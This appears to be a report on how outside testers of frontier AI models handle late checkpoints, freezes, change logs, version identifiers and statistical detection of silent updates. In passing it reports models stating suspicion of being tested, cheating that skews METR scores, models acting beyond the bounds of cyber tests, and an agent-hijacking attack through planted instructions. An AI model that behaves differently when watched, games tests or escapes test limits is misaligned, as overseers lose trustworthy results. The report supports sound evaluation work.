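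Apollo could have published its preliminary results with a warning attached. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 did something like this in April, when it reported Apollo's results and noted that 22% of samples contained a stated suspicion of a test. But readers may remember the clean result and forget the warning. By declining in this case, Apollo made sure that nobody could cite it as having cleared the model. However, the model was released without the outside assessment of deception that Apollo had set out to make, which a longer window might have avoided. The second checkpoint probably mattered less than the lack of time, because Apollo would have needed new experiments for either version.

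SecureBio had eight days to test two GPT-5.5 checkpoints, and only six were weekdays. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the later checkpoint scored higher than all the human experts on tests of biological knowledge. It also did well on multi-step tasks using tools, but did not surpass the best released models. In open-ended conversations, both checkpoints recognised high-risk requests and kept their answers brief and general. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a jailbreak could change this behaviour.

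SecureBio planned a rerun on the deployed model, which differed slightly from the version it had tested. A little more training seldom removes much knowledge of biology, so the knowledge scores probably apply to the deployed model too. The conversations are a less reliable guide to it, because refusals are easier to change and developers often adjust them late.

The GPT-5.6 card, published eleven weeks later, compares SecureBio's new results with scores for GPT-5.5. On World-Class Bio, a test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.7%. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether the GPT-5.5 score came from the released model or from one of the April checkpoints, so readers can't use it to tell how much GPT-5.5 changed before launch.

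Apollo's figures for GPT-5.5 show why that detail matters. The figure was 22% in the April card and 43% in the July card, where OpenAI called the model "a GPT-5.5 checkpoint". Apollo may have tested a different checkpoint or used a different mix of tests. Listing the snapshot identifier and test set beside each figure would have shown whether either had changed.

### A new checkpoint on day seven

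Suppose a tester has ten working days and a suite of 100 tasks, which takes five days to run at 20 tasks a day. Setting up access and fixing faults in the harness takes the first three days, so the suite starts on day four. At the end of day seven, with 80 tasks done, the developer sends a new checkpoint and asks for results on it. The tester has three days left and roughly three choices.

| Choice | Tasks on the old version | Tasks on the new version | Days left to analyse and report |
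|---|---|---|---|
| Finish on the old version | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Start again on the new version | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Finish, then run a reduced set on the new version | 100 | 20 | 1 |

Finishing the tests on the old checkpoint gives the cleanest measurement and the most time to check it. This may be the best choice if the new checkpoint differs only in tone or formatting. But the tester has to rely on the developer's account of how small the change is, and a report delivered on day ten would describe a model the developer had already replaced.

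Starting again would test the right version and cover 60 tasks on both versions, but it would leave no time to read the results. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted cheating, which suggests how far a score can mislead when nobody has read the results behind it. The suite would also be incomplete for both versions, and if the 40 missing tasks were the hardest, the new version's score would look better than it should.

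For most testers, the reduced set is the best of the three options. On day eight, the tester runs the remaining 20 tasks on the old version. On day nine, it runs a bridging test of 20 tasks from across the suite on the new version, using the same harness and settings, and compares the results with the old version's results on the same tasks. It spends day ten reading transcripts and writing.

Suppose the old version solved 60 of the 100 tasks, including 12 of the 20 in the bridging test. If the new version solves 13 of those 20, the tester can report the old version's full result and add that a short check found no sign of a large change. A moderate change could still go undetected in such a small sample. If the new version solves 18, the old version's full result probably understates the new checkpoint's performance, and the tester should say so prominently and ask for more time.

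The tester should choose the 20 tasks before seeing any results from the new version, so that the tester can't pick tasks to suit a conclusion. Tasks that the old version solved only some of the time are especially useful because they can reveal improvement or decline, while tasks it always solved can reveal only decline. If the developer has disclosed what it changed, some tasks should test those changes directly.

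The best choice would be different if the checkpoint had arrived earlier. If the window is *T* working days long, the suite takes *S* days, and analysis and writing take *W* days, a complete restart is possible only if the new checkpoint arrives by the end of day *T* − *S* − *W*. With a ten-day window, a five-day suite and one day for analysis and writing, that is day four, so a checkpoint that arrives at the end of day seven is three days too late. The tester could ask the developer for three more days, which would be enough to run the whole suite on the new checkpoint and report the results.

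In a window of 20 working days, a tester could restart the same suite as late as the end of day 14. In a window of six weekdays, which is what SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, the tester could not restart it at all. Testers who expect a second checkpoint in a window that short would do better to prepare a two-day suite, which they could rerun in full if the new version came by the end of day three.

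## Freezing the system under test and logging changes

A late checkpoint causes the most trouble when the developer and the tester haven't agreed beforehand on how to handle changes. They can agree on a freeze, which keeps a named configuration unchanged for a stated period so that changes don't get mixed into the results. They can also agree on a change log, a dated record of every change to the configuration. Changes can then still get mixed in, but the tester can work out which results they affect.

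It is unclear how often testers get a frozen system or a log of changes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers, which cover confidentiality and publication but not freezes or notice of changes. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so the full contracts may cover these too. For now, a tester who wants a freeze should expect to draft the terms.

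### Agreeing the terms

The two sides should begin by listing every layer that can affect a result: weights, system prompt, filters and their thresholds, routing, tools, reasoning and sampling settings, and the permissions on the testers' accounts. OpenAI recommends in its playbook that evaluation reports describe the model, reasoning setting, tool access, harness and safeguards, but this leaves out routing and numerical precision. Providers can store weights in a coarser number format to save memory, which can change the model's answers. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosting companies, Together AI, disclosed the format for each model. The two sides should also mark any layer on their list that the developer can't freeze.

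The list should also include the tester's own harness and scoring, because an unrecorded change in either can look like a change in the model. When METR enlarged its task suite and moved to different testing software, it reported the change and re-evaluated models under the new setup.

Next, the developer gives the whole combination one identifier, which should stand for an exact set of components and change whenever any of them changes. A name for the weights isn't enough, because UK AISI could not have used it to tell whether its copy of GPT-5.5 had the final safeguards. Product names are even vaguer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and Abraham and Bucknall could not tell from the card which snapshot had produced the results. Ideally, the developer's server returns the identifier with every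 response, so that the tester saves it automatically.

The freeze should start after setup. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to begin with small runs and launch the full one only when the evaluation works. A developer who freezes a system while the tester is still repairing the harness needlessly loses days of work. The freeze should last until the tester has read the results, because reading them often reveals runs that need repeating. In a 20-day window with three days of setup, five of running and four of reading and repeats, the freeze would cover days 4 to 12.

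A model's answers can vary between runs even when the system is perfectly frozen, so testers still need to run each task several times. The International Network notes that this variation can occur even at the sampling setting meant to remove randomness, for example because of how the provider groups requests together.

The agreement should also limit exceptions to closing a dangerous flaw, restoring a failed service, and obeying a court or regulator. An exception for "quality improvements" would cover almost any change. The developer should keep any change made under an exception as small as possible. If it ships a filter repair together with a new system prompt, the tester can't tell which one changed the results.

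The developer should give the tester notice of planned changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, calls for developers to warn auditors of upcoming changes. A sensible minimum notice period is the length of the longest run the tester can't interrupt. If an agent needs 36 hours to work through a simulated network, two days' notice lets the tester finish a run that has just begun. In an emergency, the developer may not be able to tell the tester until a few hours after the change.

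Last, the two sides decide how the schedule changes if the developer breaks the freeze. The simplest rule is to extend the deadline by the time it takes to repeat the affected runs. If a filter change affects 30 finished tasks and the tester runs 20 a day, the repeats take a day and a half, so the deadline moves by two working days, rounded up. Someone also has to pay for the repeats. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that a basic audit of a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the low end, a four-week audit would cost $15,000 per working day.

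If the launch date can't move, the tester should report results for the old configuration and state that nobody outside the company tested the new one. The agreement should guarantee the right to publish that statement, because the terms in OpenAI's excerpts require testers to submit publications for the company's written approval.

### Four arrangements

In the table, the live copy is the version that the developer keeps changing, whether or not the public can use it yet.

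| Arrangement | What it suits | Cost to developer | Cost to tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | Short tests of a nearly finished model | Work on the model stops | Little, unless an emergency breaks the freeze |
| Frozen test copy beside a live copy | Capability tests before release | A second system to run and secure | Results may describe an old version |
| Scheduled releases, with a retest after each | Safeguards under repair | Changes wait for the next date | Repeated work |
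| Free change with complete logging | Work lasting months | Every team must report its changes | Few runs share a configuration |

A full freeze gives the tester the cleanest results, but it is the hardest arrangement to get. If the developer still has two weeks of training to do, a nine-day freeze delays the release by about nine days. A full freeze makes the most sense once training has finished and the developer is only waiting to launch.

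With a separate test copy, the developer's engineers can keep working. The main drawbacks are the extra computing capacity it needs and the security risk, especially if the copy has reduced safeguards. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. The company blamed a combination of the testing setup, the controls and the models' growing capabilities. Someone needs to monitor the test copy for as long as it is running.

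By the end of testing, the frozen copy may be weeks old, and a bridging test on the newest version takes extra time. Publishing can also be harder. Under OpenAI's excerpts, outputs of unreleased snapshots are confidential, so a tester whose frozen copy is never released may need the company's written permission to publish results from it.

Under scheduled releases, the developer saves up its changes and delivers them on agreed dates, such as every second Monday. Retesting every version in full soon takes a lot of time. With a five-day suite, testing three versions in full takes 15 working days, while one full test and two one-day bridging tests take seven. OpenAI did something similar when it gave testers successive versions of o3. UK AISI also received an early version of the safeguards, according to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).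 Fixed dates would make successive releases easier for testers to plan around.

Letting the developer change the system freely and log each change suits embedded assessors, who stay for months and can't expect a company to stop work for that long. The teams responsible for the weights, prompts, filters and servers must all use the same log, and someone will probably forget to record a change. The tester's main difficulty is sample size. If the developer makes ten evenly spaced changes during a run of 100 tasks, each configuration gets about nine tasks, too few for a useful score.

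In a window of several weeks, it probably works best to measure capabilities on a frozen copy and test safeguards through scheduled releases. If the capability tests run with filters off, later filter repairs don't affect their results, so the frozen copy stays informative for longer. The safeguard testers still get each repair soon after the developer makes it.

### Urgent fixes

The main objection to a freeze is that it could leave people in danger. If a tester finds on Monday that a single prompt gets the model to help with a biological weapon, the developer should not wait until Friday of the following week to fix the flaw just so that all the tests run on the same system.

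Before release, the developer can mostly solve this problem by giving the tester a separate frozen copy. The developer can then repair the live copy while the tester continues with the frozen one, and the public will only get the repaired version. Some risk remains because employees may already be using the model and someone might steal it, as METR pointed out about GPT-5. The developer should therefore repair any version its staff use and restrict the frozen copy to the testers' accounts.

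The frozen copy also helps show whether the repair worked. If the attack fails on the repaired version but still succeeds on the frozen one, the repair probably stopped it. Without the frozen copy, the tester could not rule out that the attack failed because their harness had broken.

Attackers can exploit the same flaws that testers find in a public service. CAISI found a way past the security protections of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on a user's behalf. The attack combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The full attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Leaving them open for another two weeks to measure the success rate more precisely would have been indefensible.

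A frozen copy of ChatGPT Agent would have been less useful than a frozen copy of an unreleased model, because it would have stopped matching the public service as soon as OpenAI made the fix. It would also have been hard to build. CAISI's attack depended on flaws in the surrounding software, so a copy of the model alone would not have reproduced it. Account enforcement responds to how people use their accounts, which is difficult to recreate in a private test. An agent that browses the web will also find pages that have changed since the freeze began.

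For a live service, the agreement should let the developer fix a dangerous flaw immediately, as long as it tells the tester the same day and logs the change. The tester can then repeat the affected runs on the fixed service. The developer could misuse this exception by calling ordinary changes urgent. Requiring a written reason and the approver's name makes that harder, but the tester still has to judge whether the reason is honest.

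### What to put in a change log

A good log entry has eight fields. The time field should record when the change started and ended, because an update can take hours to reach all of a provider's servers, and a run during those hours may mix two versions. The layer comes from the list that the two sides made at the beginning. The entry also records the old and new configuration identifiers. The old identifier should match the new identifier in the previous entry, and if it doesn't, an entry is missing.

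The developer then gives a reason for the change and notes whether a tester's finding prompted it, because a fix aimed at one reported attack may do little against others. The developer should write down the expected effect before anyone tests the new version, so that the tester can check the prediction. In the last field, the tester lists any run under way during the change and any earlier runs whose results may now be out of date.

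The following log is invented. It covers a test of a model's safeguards in which the tester had finished 16 runs by 11 May.

| Time (UTC) | Layer | Old | New | Reason | Tester's finding? | Expected effect | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 09:00–09:20 | System prompt | V8K | Q3D | Users wanted shorter answers | No | Shorter answers, same refusals | 1–4 |
| 6 May, 16:30–18:10 | Output filter | Q3D | T9B | Closes a jailbreak | Yes, reported 5 May | Reported attack fails | 1–9, and 10 under way |
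| 7 May, 11:05–11:10 | Search tool | T9B | H4M | Supplier replaced its index | No | None | 3 and 11, which used search |
| 11 May, 08:00–08:30 | Weights | H4M | Z6P | Further training | No | Better coding, refusals may shift | 1–16 |

Run 10 began under one filter and may have ended under another, so the tester should keep it separate from the others. After the fourth log entry, none of the 16 runs reflects the current system, so the tester has good reason to ask for a freeze before continuing.

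A busy team is most likely to leave out entries like the third, because nobody expected the change to matter. Such changes can still matter, as Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers did.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of their own code and all relevant settings, including whether safeguards were on. Testers should also label each run with its purpose and, when they adjust a test, note what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This guidance doesn't cover safeguard testing, where the system often changes fastest, but the same records would work there. If testers and developers use the same configuration identifiers, they can easily match the testers' records to the developer's log.

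The tester may not want to share the last column. A list of affected runs can show how the test works to a developer, who could then tune the model to it. The tester can keep that column in its own copy and send the developer only a count of the runs that need repeating.

### Identifiers that reveal nothing about the model

Developers also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the privacy problem that arises when an evaluator needs information that the developer wants to keep private. The problem becomes mutual when the developer also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. For example, the developer may need proof that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, but that proof might expose the test questions.

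A precise description of a model version might reveal its architecture or how the developer improved it after the main training. But an evaluator may only need to know whether two tests used the same version, and whether that version is the one on sale. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest giving each version a unique, arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about the model, such as V8K or Q3D in the invented log. Random codes are better than sequential numbers because a jump from version 12 to version 31 would show how many versions the developer had made in between.

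An arbitrary identifier still depends on the developer's honesty, because a dishonest developer could give two different versions the same identifier. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to submit one version for testing and sell another, since the most commercially useful version may not be the one that does best in an evaluation.

A content hash, a short code computed from a file, is harder to misuse because in practice any change to the file gives a different code. Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, identifies each deployment by its hash and keeps old versions available. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who records the hash can later check that the model is identical down to the last bit. They found nothing equivalent at the other 15 providers and hosts they studied.

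The developer of a closed model could publish a hash of the weights without releasing them. Only someone with access to the weights, such as an auditor, could check the hash. A system prompt needs more care, because anyone who guesses the text can hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long, secret random string to the prompt before calculating the hash.

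A hash of a stored file doesn't prove that the company's servers are running that file. Bucknall and colleagues regard openness about versions as a feasible first step, and cryptographic proof that the tested and deployed versions match as a longer-term possibility. Until such proof is available, testers have to check the model's behaviour for signs that it has been swapped.

### Current practice and auditing proposals

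Developers already provide some of what a tester needs to track changes to a system, but the terms for freezing it are mostly still proposals. The table's figures for the nine API providers come from Abraham and Bucknall.

| Element | Status | Evidence or source |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned model names | Documented practice | All nine providers |
| Documentation of names that customers can fix to one snapshot | Documented practice | Five of nine |
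| Public list matching aliases to snapshots | Documented practice | Two of nine |
| Safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | Partly documented | Anthropic only |
| Public release notes | Documented practice | Eight of nine, mostly for launches and prices |
| Successive versions for outside testers | Documented practice | OpenAI, for o3 |
| Freeze with exceptions, notice and a deadline rule | Proposal | Absent from OpenAI's contract excerpts |
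| Log of changes to every layer | Proposal | Abraham and Bucknall, for deployed systems |
| Arbitrary version identifiers | Proposal | Bucknall and colleagues |
| Certificates that lapse when the system changes | Proposal | Brundage and colleagues |

Anthropic gets partial credit for Claude Opus 4.7, whose system card states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

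Keeping old versions available would benefit developers too. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that repeating an evaluation may require a near-identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, which is "often difficult to achieve". A developer who wants to dispute an outside result would need both.

Brundage and colleagues would let systems keep changing and make the audit's conclusions expire instead. Each certificate would list the model version, safety configuration and deployment pathway it covers, and state which changes require a new evaluation. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until it had reviewed the system. Slow-moving matters such as company governance might need a review once or twice a year, while automated monitoring would track the configuration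 continuously.

Much of this is some way off. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and in January 2026 they considered only the first achievable. It gives auditors several checkpoints and control over the filters. Automatic downgrading belongs to the third level, which they thought might be ready in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. Logs that reveal any tampering belong to the fourth, which they thought might be ready in late 2027. Until such logs exist, a tester has to trust that the developer hasn't left out or rewritten an entry.

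There is also no agreement on how large a change must be to count. Abraham and Bucknall propose a different duty for each kind of change. A large enough shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter, routing or tools would require a log entry within a fixed time, whatever its apparent effect. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, but the rule for components needs no threshold, which makes it the easiest to write into an access agreement now. It also leaves the tester to decide whether a change matters, which they can do after seeing the results.

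## Detecting changes that nobody announced

A change log can list only the changes that someone at the company knows about. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users of a deployed system experience and that the provider doesn't disclose. Sometimes the provider hasn't noticed the change. A tester who can only send requests and read answers can still look for silent updates by asking the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change.

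### Two cases from 2025

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. They were separate from the Claude Code faults of the following spring. At first they looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Willison (2025), in *9th September 2025*, quoted Anthropic's notice about two of them. One affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic later listed Opus 3 as also affected by the second fault on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025).

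*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Someone testing Sonnet 4 in the last week of August would have combined sound and degraded answers in one score, and Anthropic could not have warned them.

The other case involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to people on X, according to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat. The new instruction directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The edit bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking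 about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February, and it blamed a bad update for a third incident that year.

People noticed the May edit to Grok quickly because the answers were so strange, and xAI explained it within two days. The Claude faults lasted for weeks because most answers were still normal. Statistical checks are most useful for faults like these. The checks also have to run on the product that changed. The Grok edit applied to the bot on X, so a tester using xAI's API would probably have seen no change.

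xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, which lets a tester look up when the wording changed, though not confirm that the servers use it.

### What providers disclose

Public documents seldom help a tester catch a silent update. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard rating how well nine providers that serve their own models and seven hosting companies disclose changes. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of those seven discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. No provider offered a complete public link from the evaluated version to the one being served.

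The scorecard rates the hosts on four questions. Six hosts scored three points, and Fireworks AI scored two. One person did the scoring, though the co-author audited the evidence. A low score means that a provider discloses little, which may have little to do with how often it changes its models.

One technical clue is system_fingerprint, a code that OpenAI's older interface returns with each response and that is meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes in two months by sending one unchanged prompt to six OpenAI model names from a single account. Even the steadiest name, the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 different codes, and the most common code appeared in only 18.8% of responses. The name gpt-4.1 returned 223 different codes.

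Most of the codes probably reflect differences between servers that barely affect the answers, so treating every new code as a new model would probably cause frequent false alarms. A behavioural test of another of the six names, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, found no change between June and December 2025, although the codes come from the following spring. OpenAI now marks the field containing the codes as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

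### Running a set of probes

The tester first chooses probe prompts, a fixed set of short questions to send word for word throughout the testing window. The answers should vary a little from run to run, because a small change to the model may not alter an answer that is always the same. Some probes should resemble the tasks in the evaluation, so that a change in their answers has some bearing on the results. The tester has to keep the account, region, harness, answer length and sampling settings the same, because a change in any of them could look like a change in the model.

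As soon as the setup works, the tester records a baseline by sending each prompt many times, preferably at several times of day. Answers may differ between busy and quiet periods because of how servers group requests. The tester then compares one half of the baseline with the other. If the test indicates a change when nothing has changed, either the threshold is too low or the service is too unstable to monitor this way.

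Some services are highly unstable. In November 2025, Leshin, Shah and colleagues monitored several companies that hosted the same open model, Kimi K2 (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, 2026). At one host, DeepInfra, nearly every check flagged a change. The service run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no change.

After recording the baseline, the tester repeats the probes on a schedule, ideally before and after each block of test runs. If Tuesday morning's probes match the baseline and Wednesday morning's don't, Tuesday's runs are in doubt, but Monday's are probably fine. When probes don't match the baseline, the tester should immediately collect fresh samples to confirm the difference, then ask the developer what changed.

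If the tester has a frozen copy of the system, it makes a better baseline than old answers. The tester can send the same probes to the frozen and live copies within minutes of each other, so differences in server load matter less. The comparison can be stricter if the tester also controls the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) describes checking answers against a trusted copy that uses the same seed, which removes most of the random variation between the two.

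### Comparing two sets of answers

To decide whether the new answers differ from the old ones by more than chance, the tester can use a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built theirs on a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In words, the formula is:

MMD = average similarity between two old answers + average similarity between two new answers − 2 × average similarity between an old answer and a new one

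The test compares only answers to the same prompt. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where their tokens match. If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the MMD is close to zero.

Suppose two old answers match in 60% of positions on average, two new answers in 62%, and an old and a new answer in 58%. The MMD is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06. To check whether 0.06 is unusually large, the tester runs a permutation test, which mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give 0.06 or more, the tester concludes that the system has changed.

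Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models that they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected ten answers to each. The altered models either stored their weights in a coarser number format or carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in their output. The test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a real change about three times in four. It was much weaker when the number format was only slightly coarser. It detected further training on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

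They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers inconsistent with the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this connection, and the code is public, so others can repeat the test.

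The 11 services differed from a published original, which doesn't show that any of them changed over time. Testers of closed models have no published original, so they have to compare new answers with earlier ones from the same service. A positive result also doesn't show whether the change matters. On a set of programming tasks, MMD was only moderately correlated with the difference in accuracy.

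### Cheaper and more sensitive probes

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as logprobs, along with the answer. Logprobs show how likely the main alternatives to each chosen token were, so each request reveals much more than the answer alone would.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token back. They averaged each likely token's logprob over ten requests and used a permutation test to compare the averages with those from an earlier ten. To measure sensitivity, they made 290 altered versions of five open models, some changed by a single step of further training. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it rates a changed model as more different than an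 unchanged one (0.5 for guessing).

The main drawback is that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned logprobs. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues therefore developed a second method that needs only text. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so the model stops alternating between two answers and always gives one. To find border inputs, the tester sends random short prompts three times each, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most services.

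Leshin and colleagues instead send the same set of prompts to every service. Each check takes 800 short requests. When they altered a model on their own server, the next check detected four of five kinds of change, including a new model version and a coarser number format. The fifth, a small change in the randomness setting, took 18 checks to detect. With hourly checks, this took less than a day, but with daily checks it would have taken longer than most outside testers have had.

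| Method | What the tester needs | Sensitivity to small changes | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text answers | AUC 0.670 | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs for one token | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | The first token of each answer | AUC 0.9 | $2.20 |
| Fixed prompts, 800 requests | Short text answers | Four of five changes found at the next check | – |

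The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The border-input score comes from a larger set of altered models than the two scores above it, so small differences between it and those scores mean little.

Price matters most to someone who monitors hundreds of services all year. A tester with a two-week window would pay about $5.60 for hourly model equality tests, or perhaps $56 for a model ten times as expensive, so sensitivity matters more. But a very sensitive probe also reacts to changes too small to affect an evaluation. It is sensible to use sensitive probes as an alarm, then run a short bridging test to see whether a detected change affects the tasks being measured.

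The methods have also found changes in commercial services. Chauvin and colleagues tracked logprobs on 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Two providers replied that they could not discuss the details, though one, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. Chauvin and colleagues also used border inputs to monitor 53 services over 23 days and found lasting changes in 8. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The host Parasail confirmed a change found by Leshin and colleagues, saying it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

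These confirmations show that the alarms can be right, but there are too few confirmations to estimate how often the alarms are wrong. The border-input study also left out services costing more than $0.50 per million tokens, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive frontier models.

### Sample sizes and false alarms

The number of samples a tester needs depends mostly on the size of the change. Suppose a model gives a particular answer to one probe 90% of the time, and the tester wants to notice if this falls to 70%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall, the usual approximation for the number of samples is:

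n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 59

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, counting both rises and falls, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The tester needs 59 answers before the change and another 59 after it. Detecting a smaller change, such as a fall from 90% to 85%, takes far more, about 683 answers before and 683 after.

The same formula helps explain why a fault like those in Claude is hard to detect. Suppose a fault affects 16% of requests and lowers the rate of correct answers on those requests from 90% to 70%. The overall rate falls only to 86.8%, and detecting that drop takes about 1,570 answers on each side of the comparison. Using several probes helps. Chauvin and colleagues got better results from sampling five border inputs ten times each than from sampling one input 50 times.

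Repeated checks make a tester more likely to waste time investigating a change that never happened. If a tester makes 14 independent daily checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of checks. With 14 checks, the level for each is about 0.36%, and the number of answers needed to detect the fall from 90% to 70% rises from 59 to about 106 on each side. Checks against a shared baseline aren't fully independent, so the uncorrected risk of a false alarm would be somewhat below 51%, but the correction still keeps the overall risk within 5%.

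The correction requires the tester to decide the number of checks in advance. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by using e-values, which accumulate evidence in a way that lets the tester look at the results as often as it likes. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the difference was large and also at least 12 standard deviations above the service's recent average. Their monitoring covered a combined 42.8 years across services, or about 375,000 hourly checks, so a 5% significance level could have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms.

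### Changes that probes miss

Probes can't detect a change to a filter they never trigger. If a developer tightens its biology filter and none of the tester's 25 prompts mentions biology, sending each prompt 100 times won't reveal the change. The tester can add prompts near the edge of each filter that the system sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, and track how often it refuses them. Before the tester sends these prompts, the developer should exempt the tester's account from enforcement. Testers who receive classifier scores, as the British and American institutes have, can compare the scores directly over time.

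Probes from one account also cannot detect changes that apply only to other accounts. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that providers may serve different configurations under the same model name, depending on region, account type or experimental group. A tester should therefore run some probes from an ordinary customer account too. If the results change on only one account, the tested system has diverged from the public one.

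Agents are harder to probe than chatbots. *AgentProv* (2026) notes that services for agents increasingly return only a structured action, such as a command to use a tool, so text-based tests have little to compare. It proposes probing the model's tool use instead. Short probes can also miss faults that develop only over a long session, such as the Claude Code bug that discarded old reasoning.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the probes and keep its answers to them the same. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend publishing some probes, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a second set private and changing it over time. If the public probes show no change but the private ones do, the provider may have adapted to the public set. They also suggest sending the private probes from varied accounts and locations so that they look like ordinary traffic, though even this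 can't prove that a determined provider is serving the same model.

Testers may need permission to run these probes. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms prohibit it outright, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI contain broader restrictions on competing products. An access agreement should explicitly allow probes, including those from ordinary accounts and those run after the release.

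### What hardware attestation could prove

Probes give only statistical evidence that a system has stayed the same. Hardware attestation could give much stronger evidence, but it needs the provider's cooperation. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware calculates a code from the software loaded at launch and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's records.

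In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) show how this could connect a test to a released model. The developer loads the model into the protected environment and the tester loads the test, without either having to show the other what they loaded. The hardware signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the weights and the test, and the statement goes into a public log. When the model is later deployed, the environment runs it only if its hash matches the logged one. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the tested model.

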